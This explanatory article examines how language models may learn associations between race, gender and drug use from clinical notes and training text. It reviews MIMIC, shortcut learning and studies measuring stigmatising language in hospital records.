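# How medical records and training text give language models associations about race, gender and drug use

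## Medical notes, training text and learned shortcuts

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Hospitals, researchers and software companies use these models to extract facts from medical records, write summaries or suggest diagnoses. Some models infer things about a patient that the record does not support. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, gave several models short passages about patients' habits and found that a mention of alcohol or smoking often led the models to report drug use where there was none. The error rates also differed between men and women. Other researchers have reported similar inferences from a patient's race.

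It is fairly easy to show that a model associates drug use with race or gender, but much harder to find out where it learned the association. The same association may appear in doctors' notes, medical papers and ordinary web pages, and the companies behind the largest models publish little about their training text.

### What a clinical note contains

A clinical note is free text that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes about a patient. An admission note records why the patient came in and what the clinician found. A discharge summary covers the whole stay and ends with instructions for after the patient leaves. Most summaries follow a fixed order of headings. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) split 300,720 discharge summaries from one Boston hospital into sections and found a past medical history in 96.5% of them, a physical examination in 98% and the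 patient's gender in all of them. None of the sixteen sections it extracted was for race. A model given these summaries therefore always receives the patient's gender, but receives their race only where a clinician mentioned it.

Schwethelm and colleagues point out that clinicians choose a summary's contents in hindsight, and that it may include text copied from earlier visits and leave out doubts and alternative explanations that were considered at the time. Because of the copying, one person's careless phrase about a patient can appear in several documents.

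The part of the note that matters most here is the social history, which records tobacco, alcohol and drug use, work, housing and family. Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen (2020), in *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning*, who labelled such sections by hand for a collection known as SHAC, looked for twelve kinds of fact. Substance use, employment and living arrangements came up often. Insurance, country of origin, race, sexual orientation and the rest were infrequent. An invented example gives the flavour:

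> Social history: Former electrician, on disability. Lives with his sister. Smokes half a pack a day. Drinks 3 beers most evenings. Denies illicit drug use.

Lybarger and colleagues give each substance a status of none, current or past. The electrician's status is current for tobacco and alcohol and none for drugs. Clinicians routinely write "denies" in these sections to record a negative answer.

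### How a model learns, and how people prompt it

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous corpus. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's first predictions are close to random. After each one, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines its output, and the predictions improve over many sentences. The procedure does not separate medical knowledge from the habits of the people who wrote the text. If "cocaine" often follows "alcohol and" in the corpus, the weights shift to make that continuation more likely, whatever the reason for the pattern.

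A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. If the only candidates are "yes" with a logit of 1 and "no" with a logit of 2, their probabilities are 27% and 73%. Logits are useful to researchers because they show tendencies that the final answer hides. For example, changing the patient's race might raise the logit for "yes" from 1 to 1.8, but the model would still answer "no".

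Developers usually train a model further after pre-training. Continued pre-training repeats the same process on a narrower body of text, such as medical papers or hospital notes. Fine-tuning uses labelled examples of one task, such as social histories paired with the correct drug status. General-purpose chatbots also go through a stage in which human reviewers rate the model's responses and developers use the ratings to guide further training, according to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. This stage may suppress an association the model learned earlier without removing it.

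The user then supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the note. The user can add in-context examples, which are a few worked cases with correct answers, or ask for a chain-of-thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Neither changes the weights, so a model that stops inferring drug use from beer after three good examples has probably kept the association and will show it again when the examples are gone.

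### Three routes from text to output

A bias in text can reach a model's output by three routes.

Hospital notes used in training are one source of language models' associations about race, gender and drug use. If clinicians at a hospital doubt some patients' accounts more readily than others', or ask only some patients about drugs, a model trained on their notes learns that pattern along with the medical information.

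Language models also learn associations from web pages and medical papers, where journalists, forum users and medical researchers choose which groups to mention beside which diseases. Studies of these associations usually count co-occurrences, which are cases where two terms, such as a disease and a racial group, appear within a set distance of each other. This method takes little computation and works on billions of words, but it ignores meaning, so "denies cocaine" adds as much to the count as "uses cocaine".

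The remaining route needs no training on notes, because the bias is in the note the model reads at the time of use. Many models now read real notes this way. Schwethelm and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemini models over their Boston summaries. *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 searched 539 notes for signs of unstable housing, inside the secure cloud of the health system Providence. On copies of the notes without names, places and other identifying details, GPT-4 found fewer of the true cases but was right more often about the ones it flagged. The model was the same in each run, so the difference came from the wording of the notes.

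In practice, the prompt and the training can both affect the same answer. In the electrician's case, the line about beer is in the prompt, but any tendency to infer drug use from it must already be in the model's weights. An investigator can delete the line and ask again. If the answer changes, the line mattered, but the test doesn't show which training text led the model to respond to it that way. To find out, the investigator has to compare a model before and after it trains on medical notes, or examine the training text itself.

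### MIMIC and who may use it

Much of the research on hospital notes relies on one source, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a set of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version III covers more than 40,000 critical care patients from 2001 to 2012. Version IV is larger, with 14 years of data on over 350,000 people, according to *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset* (Barlas, 2025). The free-text notes for version IV are in a separate release, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports.

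The patients in MIMIC-III all came from one teaching hospital and are not a cross-section of the United States. Most were older adults, and the most common age group was 71 to 80. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021) reports that 71.34% of the 38,161 patients were White, 7.69% were Black and 2.37% were Asian, with race unknown for about a sixth. Any finding about how clinicians write about Black patients in MIMIC-III is therefore based on roughly 2,900 people and the staff of one hospital.

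The hospital's review board waived the need for patients' consent, on the understanding that the data would not identify anyone. The relevant US privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), lists eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* reports that the creators of version III removed these from the free text using dictionaries and pattern-matching, and shifted each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200. In version IV, three underscores replace each identifier. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the de-identification software had sometimes also deleted clinical terms and parts of headings, so a model trained on these notes learns from incomplete text.

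Access is free but restricted. Researchers must complete a course on research with human subjects, obtain approval as credentialed users and sign an agreement with PhysioNet, the platform that hosts the data. They agree to use the records only for scientific research, not to try to identify anyone and not to share access. In an April 2024 guideline posted with Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues' *MIMIC-IV* (2021), the maintainers said that anyone who trains a model on MIMIC should treat the model as containing sensitive information and share it only under the same agreement.

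Commercial chatbots raised a new problem because pasting a note into one sends it to another company. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. Researchers who use a cloud service must make sure that the provider does not keep the data, train models on it or let employees see it. Schwethelm and colleagues had such an arrangement with Google when they used Gemini models to process about 300,000 Boston summaries, so none of that text should have been used to train later Gemini models.

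### Whether general models train on patient notes

A language model developer could lawfully license de-identified clinical notes. HIPAA restricts the sharing of identifiable records, but the restriction no longer applies once the identifiers are removed, which is why MIMIC can circulate, as Barlas notes. HealthVerity, a health data company, advertises a de-identified dataset drawn from more than 2.5 billion clinical notes and offers it for research and commercial use. Its announcement is about drug companies and medical research, and it names no language model developer as a customer.

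MIMIC itself is unlikely to be in a commercial model's training data. Its users agree to use it only for scientific research, and the files require a login. Anthropic says its web crawler does not open password-protected pages, and OpenAI says it does not intentionally collect data from sources behind paywalls. Outsiders cannot check these claims.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their training data in categories. OpenAI lists publicly available internet content, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Anthropic's list is similar and includes "non-public datasets obtained from businesses", which may or may not include hospital notes. Neither company mentions medical records in these documents.

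A California law in force since January 1, 2026 was supposed to reveal more about training data. It requires developers to publish a summary covering twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain personal information. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compared the first responses and found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified a specific dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long. It states that the datasets contain trillions of tokens and that some of the data may include personal information.

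Between January and March 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity each launched a health product that connects to a person's medical records. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, each company promises not to train on health data. The promise covers the records that customers connect, so it doesn't reveal what text the underlying model learned from.

Nobody outside the companies that make the large commercial models knows whether those models were trained on licensed patient notes. Their training data very probably included small amounts of real note text, because some of it is on the open web. Lybarger and colleagues mention MTSamples, a public website of de-identified notes that earlier researchers used, and papers on MIMIC include short extracts from real summaries as illustrations. Attributing a chatbot's bias to hospital records is a hypothesis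 about training data that the developer has not described. But when researchers have trained a model on MIMIC themselves, anyone with credentials can inspect the text.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that often goes with the right answer in the training data but is not evidence for it in the case at hand. Invented numbers make the idea concrete. They are far higher than real rates of drug use, to keep the arithmetic simple. Take 1,000 patients whose notes all record both alcohol and drugs correctly:

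| | Uses drugs | Uses no drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks alcohol | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Does not drink | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A model could instead follow a rule that ignores the line about drugs and answers "drug use" for every drinker and "no drug use" for everybody else. This rule is right for 750 patients, 300 of them drinkers and 450 non-drinkers. Tossing a coin would be right for about 500, and always answering "no drug use" would be right for 650. Adopting the rule therefore improves a model's accuracy during training, at least until it learns to read the line about drugs. But the rule is wrong for all 200 drinkers who use no drugs, including the electrician, even though four words in his note give the correct answer.

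People who argue about bias in medical models often confuse three things, which the table helps to distinguish. The first is an association that is true of a population. Among these 1,000 patients, 60% of drinkers and 10% of non-drinkers use drugs, and a model that reproduces those figures when asked for them is correct.

A language model could also learn an exaggerated association from text in which every sentence is true. For example, it might behave as if 90% of drinkers used drugs because people write more about drinkers who use drugs than about those who don't. Comparing that figure with a good survey would reveal the error, and more representative training text might correct it.

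Neither remedy helps when an association is true but the task depends only on the individual's record. If the model's 60% figure is exactly right, a health planner deciding how many treatment places to fund should use it. Someone extracting the electrician's drug status should not, because his note already gives the answer. If the note didn't mention drugs, the correct output would be "unknown", and the 60% figure would not justify writing "current". Diagnosis falls between these two tasks. A doctor who has no test results yet may reasonably start from how common a disease is among similar patients, provided that the figure is accurate and the doctor revises the estimate when better evidence arrives. Whether an association counts as bias therefore depends partly on what the user asked the model to do.

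The usual measure of this kind of error is the false positive rate, the share of truly negative cases that a model labels positive. Sakib and colleagues write it as FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of false positives and TN the number of true negatives. For the alcohol rule, that is 200/(200 + 450), or about 31%. But the rate is 100% among drinkers and zero among non-drinkers, and only the gap between the two groups points to alcohol as the cue. A model that wrongly reported drug use for 31% of non-users in both groups would have the same overall rate but a different fault. The measure also leaves out the users whom a model misses, so a model that answered "no drug use" for everyone would have a false positive rate of zero while missing all 350 people in the table who use drugs.

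## Stigmatising language in hospital notes

A language model can learn to connect race with drug use or bad character from hospital notes only if clinicians write differently about patients of different races. To look for such differences, medical researchers have searched millions of notes for stigmatising language, meaning words that cast doubt on, blame or belittle the patient. Nearly every team has found some, but the reported rates range from under 1% of notes to 71%, mostly because the teams counted different words.

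### Doubt, blame and maligning

*Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021) describes five kinds of negative language found in 600 outpatient notes, including disapproval, stereotypes of race or class, and hints that the patient was not telling the truth. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: doubt, blame and maligning.

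The word "claims" expresses doubt about what a patient says. The electrician in the invented social history "denies illicit drug use". If the clinician had written that he claims not to use drugs, the note would record the same answer, but the next reader might suspect the electrician of lying.

The word "noncompliant" blames the patient. Huang and colleagues give the example of a man who misses doses of his diuretics, drugs that help the body get rid of excess fluid. In the stigmatising version, he is "intermittently noncompliant" and has "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, with "trouble" in quotation marks. In the neutral version, he has not been able to take the drugs consistently because he has difficulty getting there. The quotation marks cast doubt on his explanation, so a single sentence can contain two types of stigmatising language, blame and doubt.

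"Narcotic dependent" falls under maligning, a category that covers insults and negative stereotypes. The patient in this example has sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain and, in the United States, mainly affects Black people. The phrase "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" suggests an addict who comes to the emergency department for drugs. The neutral version is longer but gives the next doctor more information, recording that he has about 8 to 10 pain crises a year, for which he typically needs opioids.

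Whether a word casts doubt on a patient or describes them negatively depends on the sentence around it. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) treats "he insists he has stopped drinking" as doubt, but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the patient sound demanding but not dishonest. *Negative Patient Descriptors* (Sun, Oliwa and colleagues, 2022) had to exclude "non-compliant balloon" because the phrase refers to a piece of medical equipment.

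### How often clinicians use it

In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) searched for stigmatising language in 48,651 admission notes that 1,932 clinicians wrote at one academic medical centre in 2018. Their word lists came from language guides and earlier research on diabetes, substance use disorder and chronic pain. They reported stigmatising language in 1,197 notes, or 2.5%. Counting only the terms listed for each condition, the rate was 6.9% in notes about patients with diabetes, 3.4% for substance use disorder and 0.7% for chronic pain.

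These rates are hard to reconcile with the word counts in the same article. The list for substance use disorder includes "abuse", which appeared 3,478 times in the 6,197 notes about patients with that diagnosis, not counting the phrase "substance abuse", which is listed separately. The article classes only 209 of those notes as stigmatising, so each would have to contain the word about 17 times on average. In the notes about chronic pain, "narcotic" and "narcotics" appeared 516 times, but only 37 notes are classed as stigmatising. "Drug seeking", "malingering" and "secondary gain" (a suspicion that the patient profits from being ill) appeared 42 times in total, which is much more consistent with 37 notes. The percentages probably leave out some of the most common words on the lists. If so, 2.5% is a low estimate even by the article's definition.

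The result is very different when the count includes "abuse". In *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, Weiner, Lo and colleagues (2023) searched 546,309 notes for terms that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against. The notes came from 30,391 patients, all with a substance-related diagnosis. They found such terms, most often "abuse" or "substance abuse", in 18.4% of the notes, and 61.6% of the patients had at least one note containing them. Recovery Research Institute's summary of the study, *An innovative method to track stigmatizing language in addiction treatment clinical notes*, gives rates of 59% for history and physical notes (which give a full account of the patient and the reason for the visit), 15% for progress notes and 2% for nursing notes.

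This study is the source of the range "42.8% to 59.1%". *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) quotes it for history and physical notes, consultation notes and discharge summaries. The paper does not mention that every patient in the study had a substance-related diagnosis, so a reader would conclude that about half of all such notes contain stigmatising language.

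Himmelstein's 3.4% and Weiner's 59% come from similar patients and notes, and probably from the same health system, Mass General Brigham in New England. Clinicians there are very unlikely to have changed their language enough between 2018 and 2021 to explain the gap. The word "abuse" can account for most of it. Weiner and colleagues counted the word even where it was part of a template, and they counted 635 mentions of Alcoholics Anonymous because the name contains "alcoholic".

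The range for expressions of doubt is even wider. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, found doubt in 71.0% of 54,936 admission notes. Their thirteen terms include "denies" and "reports", which each appeared in about 42% of notes, while "claims" appeared in 0.27%. They argue that "the patient reports numbness" allows a clinician to stay noncommittal in a way that "the patient had numbness" does not. That is true, but a clinician who has only the patient's word may have good reason to record the source. By this standard, the electrician's note and a large share of all social histories express doubt.

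Beach and colleagues left such words out because clinicians often use them without meaning to express doubt. They searched 13 million notes from a five-hospital health system for plainer signs of doubt, such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unclear or unreliable account), and found at least one in 0.82% of the notes. In *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 15 million notes from New York's public hospitals for nine terms describing conflict or a bad attitude, such as "combative" and "unpleasant", and found them in 0.6%.

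Software and people also produce different counts, because a simple search matches a word whatever it means and a human reader then discards many of the matches. Chen and colleagues used 5,043 sentences from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, each containing a potentially stigmatising word. An earlier team had labelled the sentences by hand and judged 64.4% of them stigmatising. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from Weiner's 42.8% to a wider choice of terms, but Weiner's figure is a share of notes rather than of preselected sentences. Lai, Muniyappa and colleagues, in *Identification and Analysis of Context-Specific Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes*, checked 21 commonly listed terms against samples from 80 million notes. They found only five that were almost always stigmatising: "refuse", "narcotic", "substance abuse", "combative" and "hysterical".

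Human readers, however, notice slights that contain no listed word. In *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records*, researchers coded internal medicine notes by content and found negative attitudes in 18.0% of the notes about patients with serious mental illness and 11.7% of those about a matched group without it. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the rate that Beach and colleagues found with their short word list.

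There is no single correct rate. The narrow counts are better evidence of what clinicians think of their patients. The broad counts are more useful for judging what a model could learn, because it trains on the phrase "substance abuse" whether a clinician wrote it with hostility or it came with the template.

### Differences between Black and White patients

At the hospital in Himmelstein's study, notes about Black patients were more likely to contain stigmatising language than notes about White patients, by 0.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18). That is about 7 extra notes in every 1,000, or 26.8% of the average rate of 2.5%. *Stigmatizing Language in EHR Notes Reveals Implicit Bias Concerns* (EHRIntelligence) reported that notes about Black patients were "67 percent more likely" to contain such language. The writer evidently mistook percentage points for a percentage.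 *Negative Language in Medical Records More Common for Black Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2022) correctly gave the figure as "nearly 1.3 times".

The gap was wider among patients with one of the three conditions. For substance use disorder, it was 2.16 points on an average rate of 3.4%, a relative difference of about 64%, so the wrong figure happens to be nearly right for this smaller group. The gap was 2.11 points for diabetes and 1.00 point for chronic pain, but the chronic pain result is based on only 37 notes and could easily change with a few more.

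Sun and colleagues found a larger difference in Chicago. They searched 40,113 history and physical notes about 18,459 patients for fifteen descriptors, including "refuse", "agitated" and "noncompliant". They sorted 6,818 sentences by hand into negative, positive and irrelevant uses, and trained software on two-thirds of them. On the remaining third, the software scored 0.935 on F1, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect. Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* that this was the only one of nine early studies to measure how accurately software recognised such language.

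The notes of 8.2% of patients in Sun's study contained at least one negative descriptor. The adjusted odds of having such a descriptor were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 4% of White patients had a negative descriptor in their notes, for example, their odds would be 4 to 96, and 2.54 times those odds corresponds to a probability of 9.6%. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities when an event is rare, but it is always somewhat further from 1.

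Most of the other teams also compared Black and White patients. *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools* (Walker, Love and colleagues, 2025) did so for the notes in MIMIC-III.

| Study | Language counted | Black patients compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Terms about diabetes, substance use and pain | 0.67 percentage points more notes |
| Sun and colleagues | Fifteen negative descriptors | Odds 2.54 times as high |
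| Beach and colleagues | Words that undermine credibility | Odds 1.29 times as high |
| Lee and colleagues | "Claims", "denies", "reports" and ten similar terms | Odds 1.21 times as high |
| Walker and colleagues | Stigmatising labels | Rate 1.16 times as high |
| Walker and colleagues | Words of doubt | Rate 1.06 times as high, not significant |
| Weiner and colleagues | Discouraged terms for drug and alcohol use | No significant difference |
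| Gogia and colleagues | Nine terms for conflict or bad attitude | Lower: 4.1% of patients against 4.7% |

Sun's odds ratio of 2.54 is much higher than the others, partly because Sun's model accounts for each patient's own tendency to attract such words. Models of this type generally give larger odds ratios than the averaging method that Beach and colleagues used. The hospitals and word lists also differ, so 2.54 is not a sound estimate of the bias in American medical records as a whole.

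In New York, by contrast, Gogia and colleagues found higher odds of stigmatising language for White patients (1.5) than for Black patients (1.2), even after adjusting for homelessness, substance use disorder, insurance and other factors. They left out disease-specific terms, and their final list did not include "noncompliant" or "refused", the words of blame that contribute most to the racial gap in other studies. The remaining terms are mostly maligning. White patients who rely on a public hospital system may also have problems that the adjustment did not capture. The result is still a good reason not to assume that every kind of stigmatising language falls mainly on Black patients.

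In Weiner's study, 65% of Black patients and 63% of White patients who already had a substance-related diagnosis had at least one note with a discouraged term, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. "Abuse" was so common in these notes that clinicians apparently use it for most patients with the diagnosis. Himmelstein's narrower count did find a racial gap among patients with substance use disorder, which suggests that race has more effect on the use of rarer, harsher words.

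Beach and colleagues looked most closely at which patients clinicians believe. They separated language that questions a patient's sincerity, such as "claims" and "insists", from language that questions competence, such as "poor historian". Compared with White patients, clinicians were more likely to question Black patients' sincerity (adjusted odds ratio 1.16) and competence (1.50), and less likely to call them good or reliable historians (0.82). They were less likely to doubt Asian patients (0.85) and more likely to praise them as historians (1.30). For Hispanic patients, neither difference was significant overall.

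The same study found that, after adjustment, "drug seeking" and "narcotic seeking" were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about everyone else, contrary to the stereotype. Every other word group that undermined credibility was more common in notes about Black patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these two phrases for Black patients because they know the stereotype, though their data could not test this. Himmelstein and colleagues found "drug seeking" more often in notes about Black patients, but their result was based on 26 uses and was not adjusted. The evidence that clinicians use this phrase more often for Black patients is therefore weaker than the evidence on "noncompliant" or "poor historian".

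Differences between men and women are smaller and less consistent. In the notes Weiner studied, the odds of a discouraged term were slightly higher for men (odds ratio 1.17). Among patients with substance use disorder in Himmelstein's study, the rate of stigmatising language was 1.1 percentage points lower for women. In MIMIC-III, the rate of doubting words was 1.25 times as high in men's notes as in women's. Walker and colleagues point out that earlier research had found more disbelief towards women, and suggest that alcohol and drug cases in intensive care, which involve more men, may explain the reversal.

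Stigmatising language often varies more with poverty and diagnosis than with race. In MIMIC-III, patients with government insurance had 2.46 times as many stigmatising labels per note as those with private insurance, and patients with opioid use disorder had 2.79 times as many as those without it. Neither comparison adjusts for the other factor or for race, so the differences overlap. In New York, 15.9% of homeless patients had at least one listed term in their records, compared with 3.1% of patients overall.

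### Other explanations for the gap

A higher rate of stigmatising language in one group's notes does not prove that clinicians are prejudiced against that group. Perhaps more Black patients in these hospitals had missed doses or refused a test, for reasons such as cost, transport or distrust of doctors, and the notes recorded this accurately. Researchers therefore adjust for differences between patients by comparing those who are alike in characteristics such as age, insurance and diagnoses.

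In Beach's data, the odds of language that questioned a patient's sincerity were 1.65 times as high for Black patients before any adjustment. Adjusting for age, gender, insurance and use of an interpreter reduced this to 1.31. Further adjustment for substance use disorder, severe mental illness, hospital department and type of clinician reduced it to 1.16. The measured factors therefore accounted for most of the original gap, and better measurements might remove more of it. But adjustment did not reduce the gap for "poor historian" and similar phrases, for which the odds were 1.46 times as high before adjustment and 1.50 times as high after it.

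Two other checks suggest that the gap doesn't merely reflect how ill or difficult the patients were. Sun and colleagues repeated their analysis without patients who had delirium, substance use or other psychiatric diagnoses, since staff might have good reason to describe these patients as agitated or uncooperative. The odds ratio rose to 2.88. Himmelstein and colleagues repeated theirs using neutral alternatives to the stigmatising terms and found no racial pattern. If Black patients simply had more of the relevant behaviour to record, the neutral terms should also have been more frequent in their notes.

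Neither check is conclusive. Himmelstein and colleagues had no data on income or education. None of these studies had an independent record of what patients did, such as pharmacy refills, to check whether patients described as "noncompliant" had missed doses. Without one, a researcher cannot tell whether clinicians use the word more readily for Black patients or see more missed doses among them.

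Adjustment can also hide part of the bias being measured. For example, a clinician who is quick to suspect drug use in Black patients may record more diagnoses of substance use disorder among them, and adjusting for those diagnoses removes some of the effect of that suspicion. Sun and colleagues also reported unadjusted figures because insurance and illness are partly results of inequality.

The unadjusted figures are more relevant to what a language model learns, because no one balances the patients by age or diagnosis before training. If "insists" appears more often in notes about Black patients, the model can learn that association whether it came from prejudice, poverty or an accurate record of a dispute. The cause still matters to a hospital that wants to change how its staff write.

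### What the words do to clinicians

Sun and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that tested whether such language affects the next clinician. At an urban academic medical centre, 413 medical students and residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) each read one of two notes about an invented 28-year-old man who came to the emergency department with sickle cell pain. The notes had the same medical content, but their wording differed in about twenty places. In the stigmatising note he was "narcotic dependent" and insisted that his pain was "still a 10", while in the neutral one he still had 10/10 pain. The researchers took the stigmatising phrases from real records at the same centre.

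Participants then completed a questionnaire about their attitude to the patient, scored from 7 to 35. The average was 20.3 after the stigmatising note and 25.1 after the neutral one. The residents, about 180 people, also chose his pain treatment, starting with one of four options that ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. Their choices averaged 4.7 after the stigmatising note and 5.3 after the neutral one, on a scale of treatment intensity from 2 to 7. Both differences had p-values below 0.001. A correction in October 2018 replaced the slightly different averages in the paper's abstract.

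Many participants noticed the tone. Of those who read the neutral note, 88% thought the doctor who wrote it had a neutral or positive attitude, compared with 45% of those who read the stigmatising note. The stigmatising note still affected the group as a whole. But it contained far more stigmatising language than most real notes, and the experiment cannot show which of the twenty changes mattered. Some changes added details about the patient's life, such as his girlfriend's shoes on the bed and a request for a bus token, so the effect cannot be attributed to vocabulary alone.

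*Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial on opioid withdrawal. The researchers randomly gave 366 students from three Chicago-area medical schools a stigmatising or a neutral account of the same fictional patient and asked two multiple-choice questions about treatment. The 191 students who read the stigmatising account chose less effective treatment (p = 0.027). The effect was small. The wording accounted for 1.3% of the variation in the students' answers (eta squared = 0.013), a difference of a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who had received more teaching about substance use disorders chose better treatment, and the amount of teaching accounted for 3.3% of the variation.

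Both experiments randomly assigned trainees to read different versions of notes about invented patients. They show that a note's wording can change a treatment decision, but they do not measure harm to real hospital patients.

Some of these words, such as "noncompliant", contain information the next clinician needs. If a hospital doctor doesn't know that a patient with diabetes has not been taking insulin at home, the doctor may order the full prescribed dose and drive the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. Himmelstein and colleagues concede that clinicians may find it hard to document care accurately without words such as "nonadherence". Beach and colleagues say that they do not want to stop clinicians from recording justified doubt, and that a single use of a word does not show bias against a particular patient.

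The objection also shows a weakness in the paired notes. In the sickle cell experiment, the patient "refuses his oxygen mask" in one version and "is not tolerating the oxygen mask" in the other. These claims differ, because a patient may refuse a mask he could tolerate. Huang's neutral sentence about the diuretics states as fact that the pharmacy was hard to reach, which the clinician may not know. Some of the effect on readers may therefore come from what the notes say about the patient, as well as from their tone.

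It does not justify most of the phrases, however, because a more specific sentence usually preserves the information. A doctor who reads "has not taken insulin for a week because of the cost" knows to be careful with the dose and learns of a problem that someone could address. "Noncompliant with insulin" omits both the period and the reason. Beach and colleagues suggest replacing "poor historian" with "patient is uncertain of some details", which shows that the history needs checking without discrediting everything the patient has said.

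## How the social history section is written, and for whom

Clinicians seldom write a social history from scratch. Much of the text comes from templates, tick boxes and earlier notes, and in the last few years software that listens to the consultation has begun to draft parts of some notes. A language model trained on the notes learns the patterns these methods produce, even where the patterns have little to do with the patients. It also learns from clinicians' choices about whom to ask about drug use and whom to test for drugs.

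### Templates and tick boxes

A template is ready-made text, sometimes with blanks, that the record system inserts into a note. *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) quotes the line "Tobacco use: _ Alcohol: _ Drug Use: _" from University of Washington notes. In the competition it describes, teams trained software on Boston notes and tested it on the University of Washington notes. Some programs extracted substance use from template lines that nobody had filled in.

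Other templates are prefilled with an answer, such as "Denies tobacco, alcohol, illicits", which the clinician changes only if the patient says something different. Because leaving the default takes no effort, it can end up in the note of a patient whom nobody asked, and the next reader cannot tell it from a real answer.

Record systems also store social history as separate entries outside the notes. *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Augment Structured Social Determinants of Health Data* (2022) counted 733,591 of these entries for 297,581 University of Washington patients. In Op-Med's *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?*, the palliative care doctor Lindsey Ulin points out that hundreds of stigmatising terms also appear in billing codes and dropdown menus, so a clinician can add one with a click.

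Templates usually put tobacco, alcohol and drugs in one sentence because clinicians ask about them together. Often one verb covers all three, so a single "denies" marks them all as none. If the patient drinks, that sentence no longer fits and the clinician has to write something new, as in the electrician's "Drinks 3 beers most evenings. Denies illicit drug use."

A model trained on these templated notes may learn to associate the answers about alcohol and drugs as well as the words themselves, because a patient recorded as denying alcohol is nearly always recorded as denying drugs too.

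Defaults can create a link in the notes between drinking and drug use that does not exist among the patients. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 40 of whom drink, and 10% of both drinkers and non-drinkers use drugs. For the 60 non-drinkers, the clinician leaves in place the default sentence denying alcohol and drug use. For the 40 drinkers, the clinician has to rewrite that sentence, asks about drugs while doing so, and gets honest answers. The notes then record drug use in 4 of the 40 drinkers and none of the 60 non-drinkers, although 6 of the non-drinkers use drugs. The size of this effect in real notes is unknown, because a note does not show which of its denials began as defaults.

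### Copied text

The largest measurement of copying is *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). It covers every note about an adult patient that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system based in Philadelphia, wrote from 2015 to 2020. There were 104 million notes on nearly 2 million people, containing 33 billion words. A program marked any run of ten consecutive words as a duplicate if the same words had appeared in an earlier note about that patient or earlier in the same note.

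By this test, 50.1% of all words were copied. Note writers had taken 54.1% of the copied text from their own earlier writing and the rest from colleagues. In four common types of note, the duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The share was also higher in longer records, levelling off near 60%.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the record system, which requires a new note for every visit, rather than to laziness. Copying also keeps long-standing facts where the next clinician will see them. But they warn that it spreads mistakes until there are too many copies to correct. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that stigmatising terms spread in the same way.

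The method missed paraphrases, so the true amount of duplication was probably higher, although some matches between authors may have come from shared templates. It also compared each patient's notes only with that patient's other notes. "Denies tobacco, alcohol, illicits" is too short to count as duplication by itself, and its appearance in other patients' records would not count at all. The 50.1% figure is therefore a poor measure of the use of stock phrases. It also cannot be applied directly to MIMIC-III, whose notes are older and come from another hospital.

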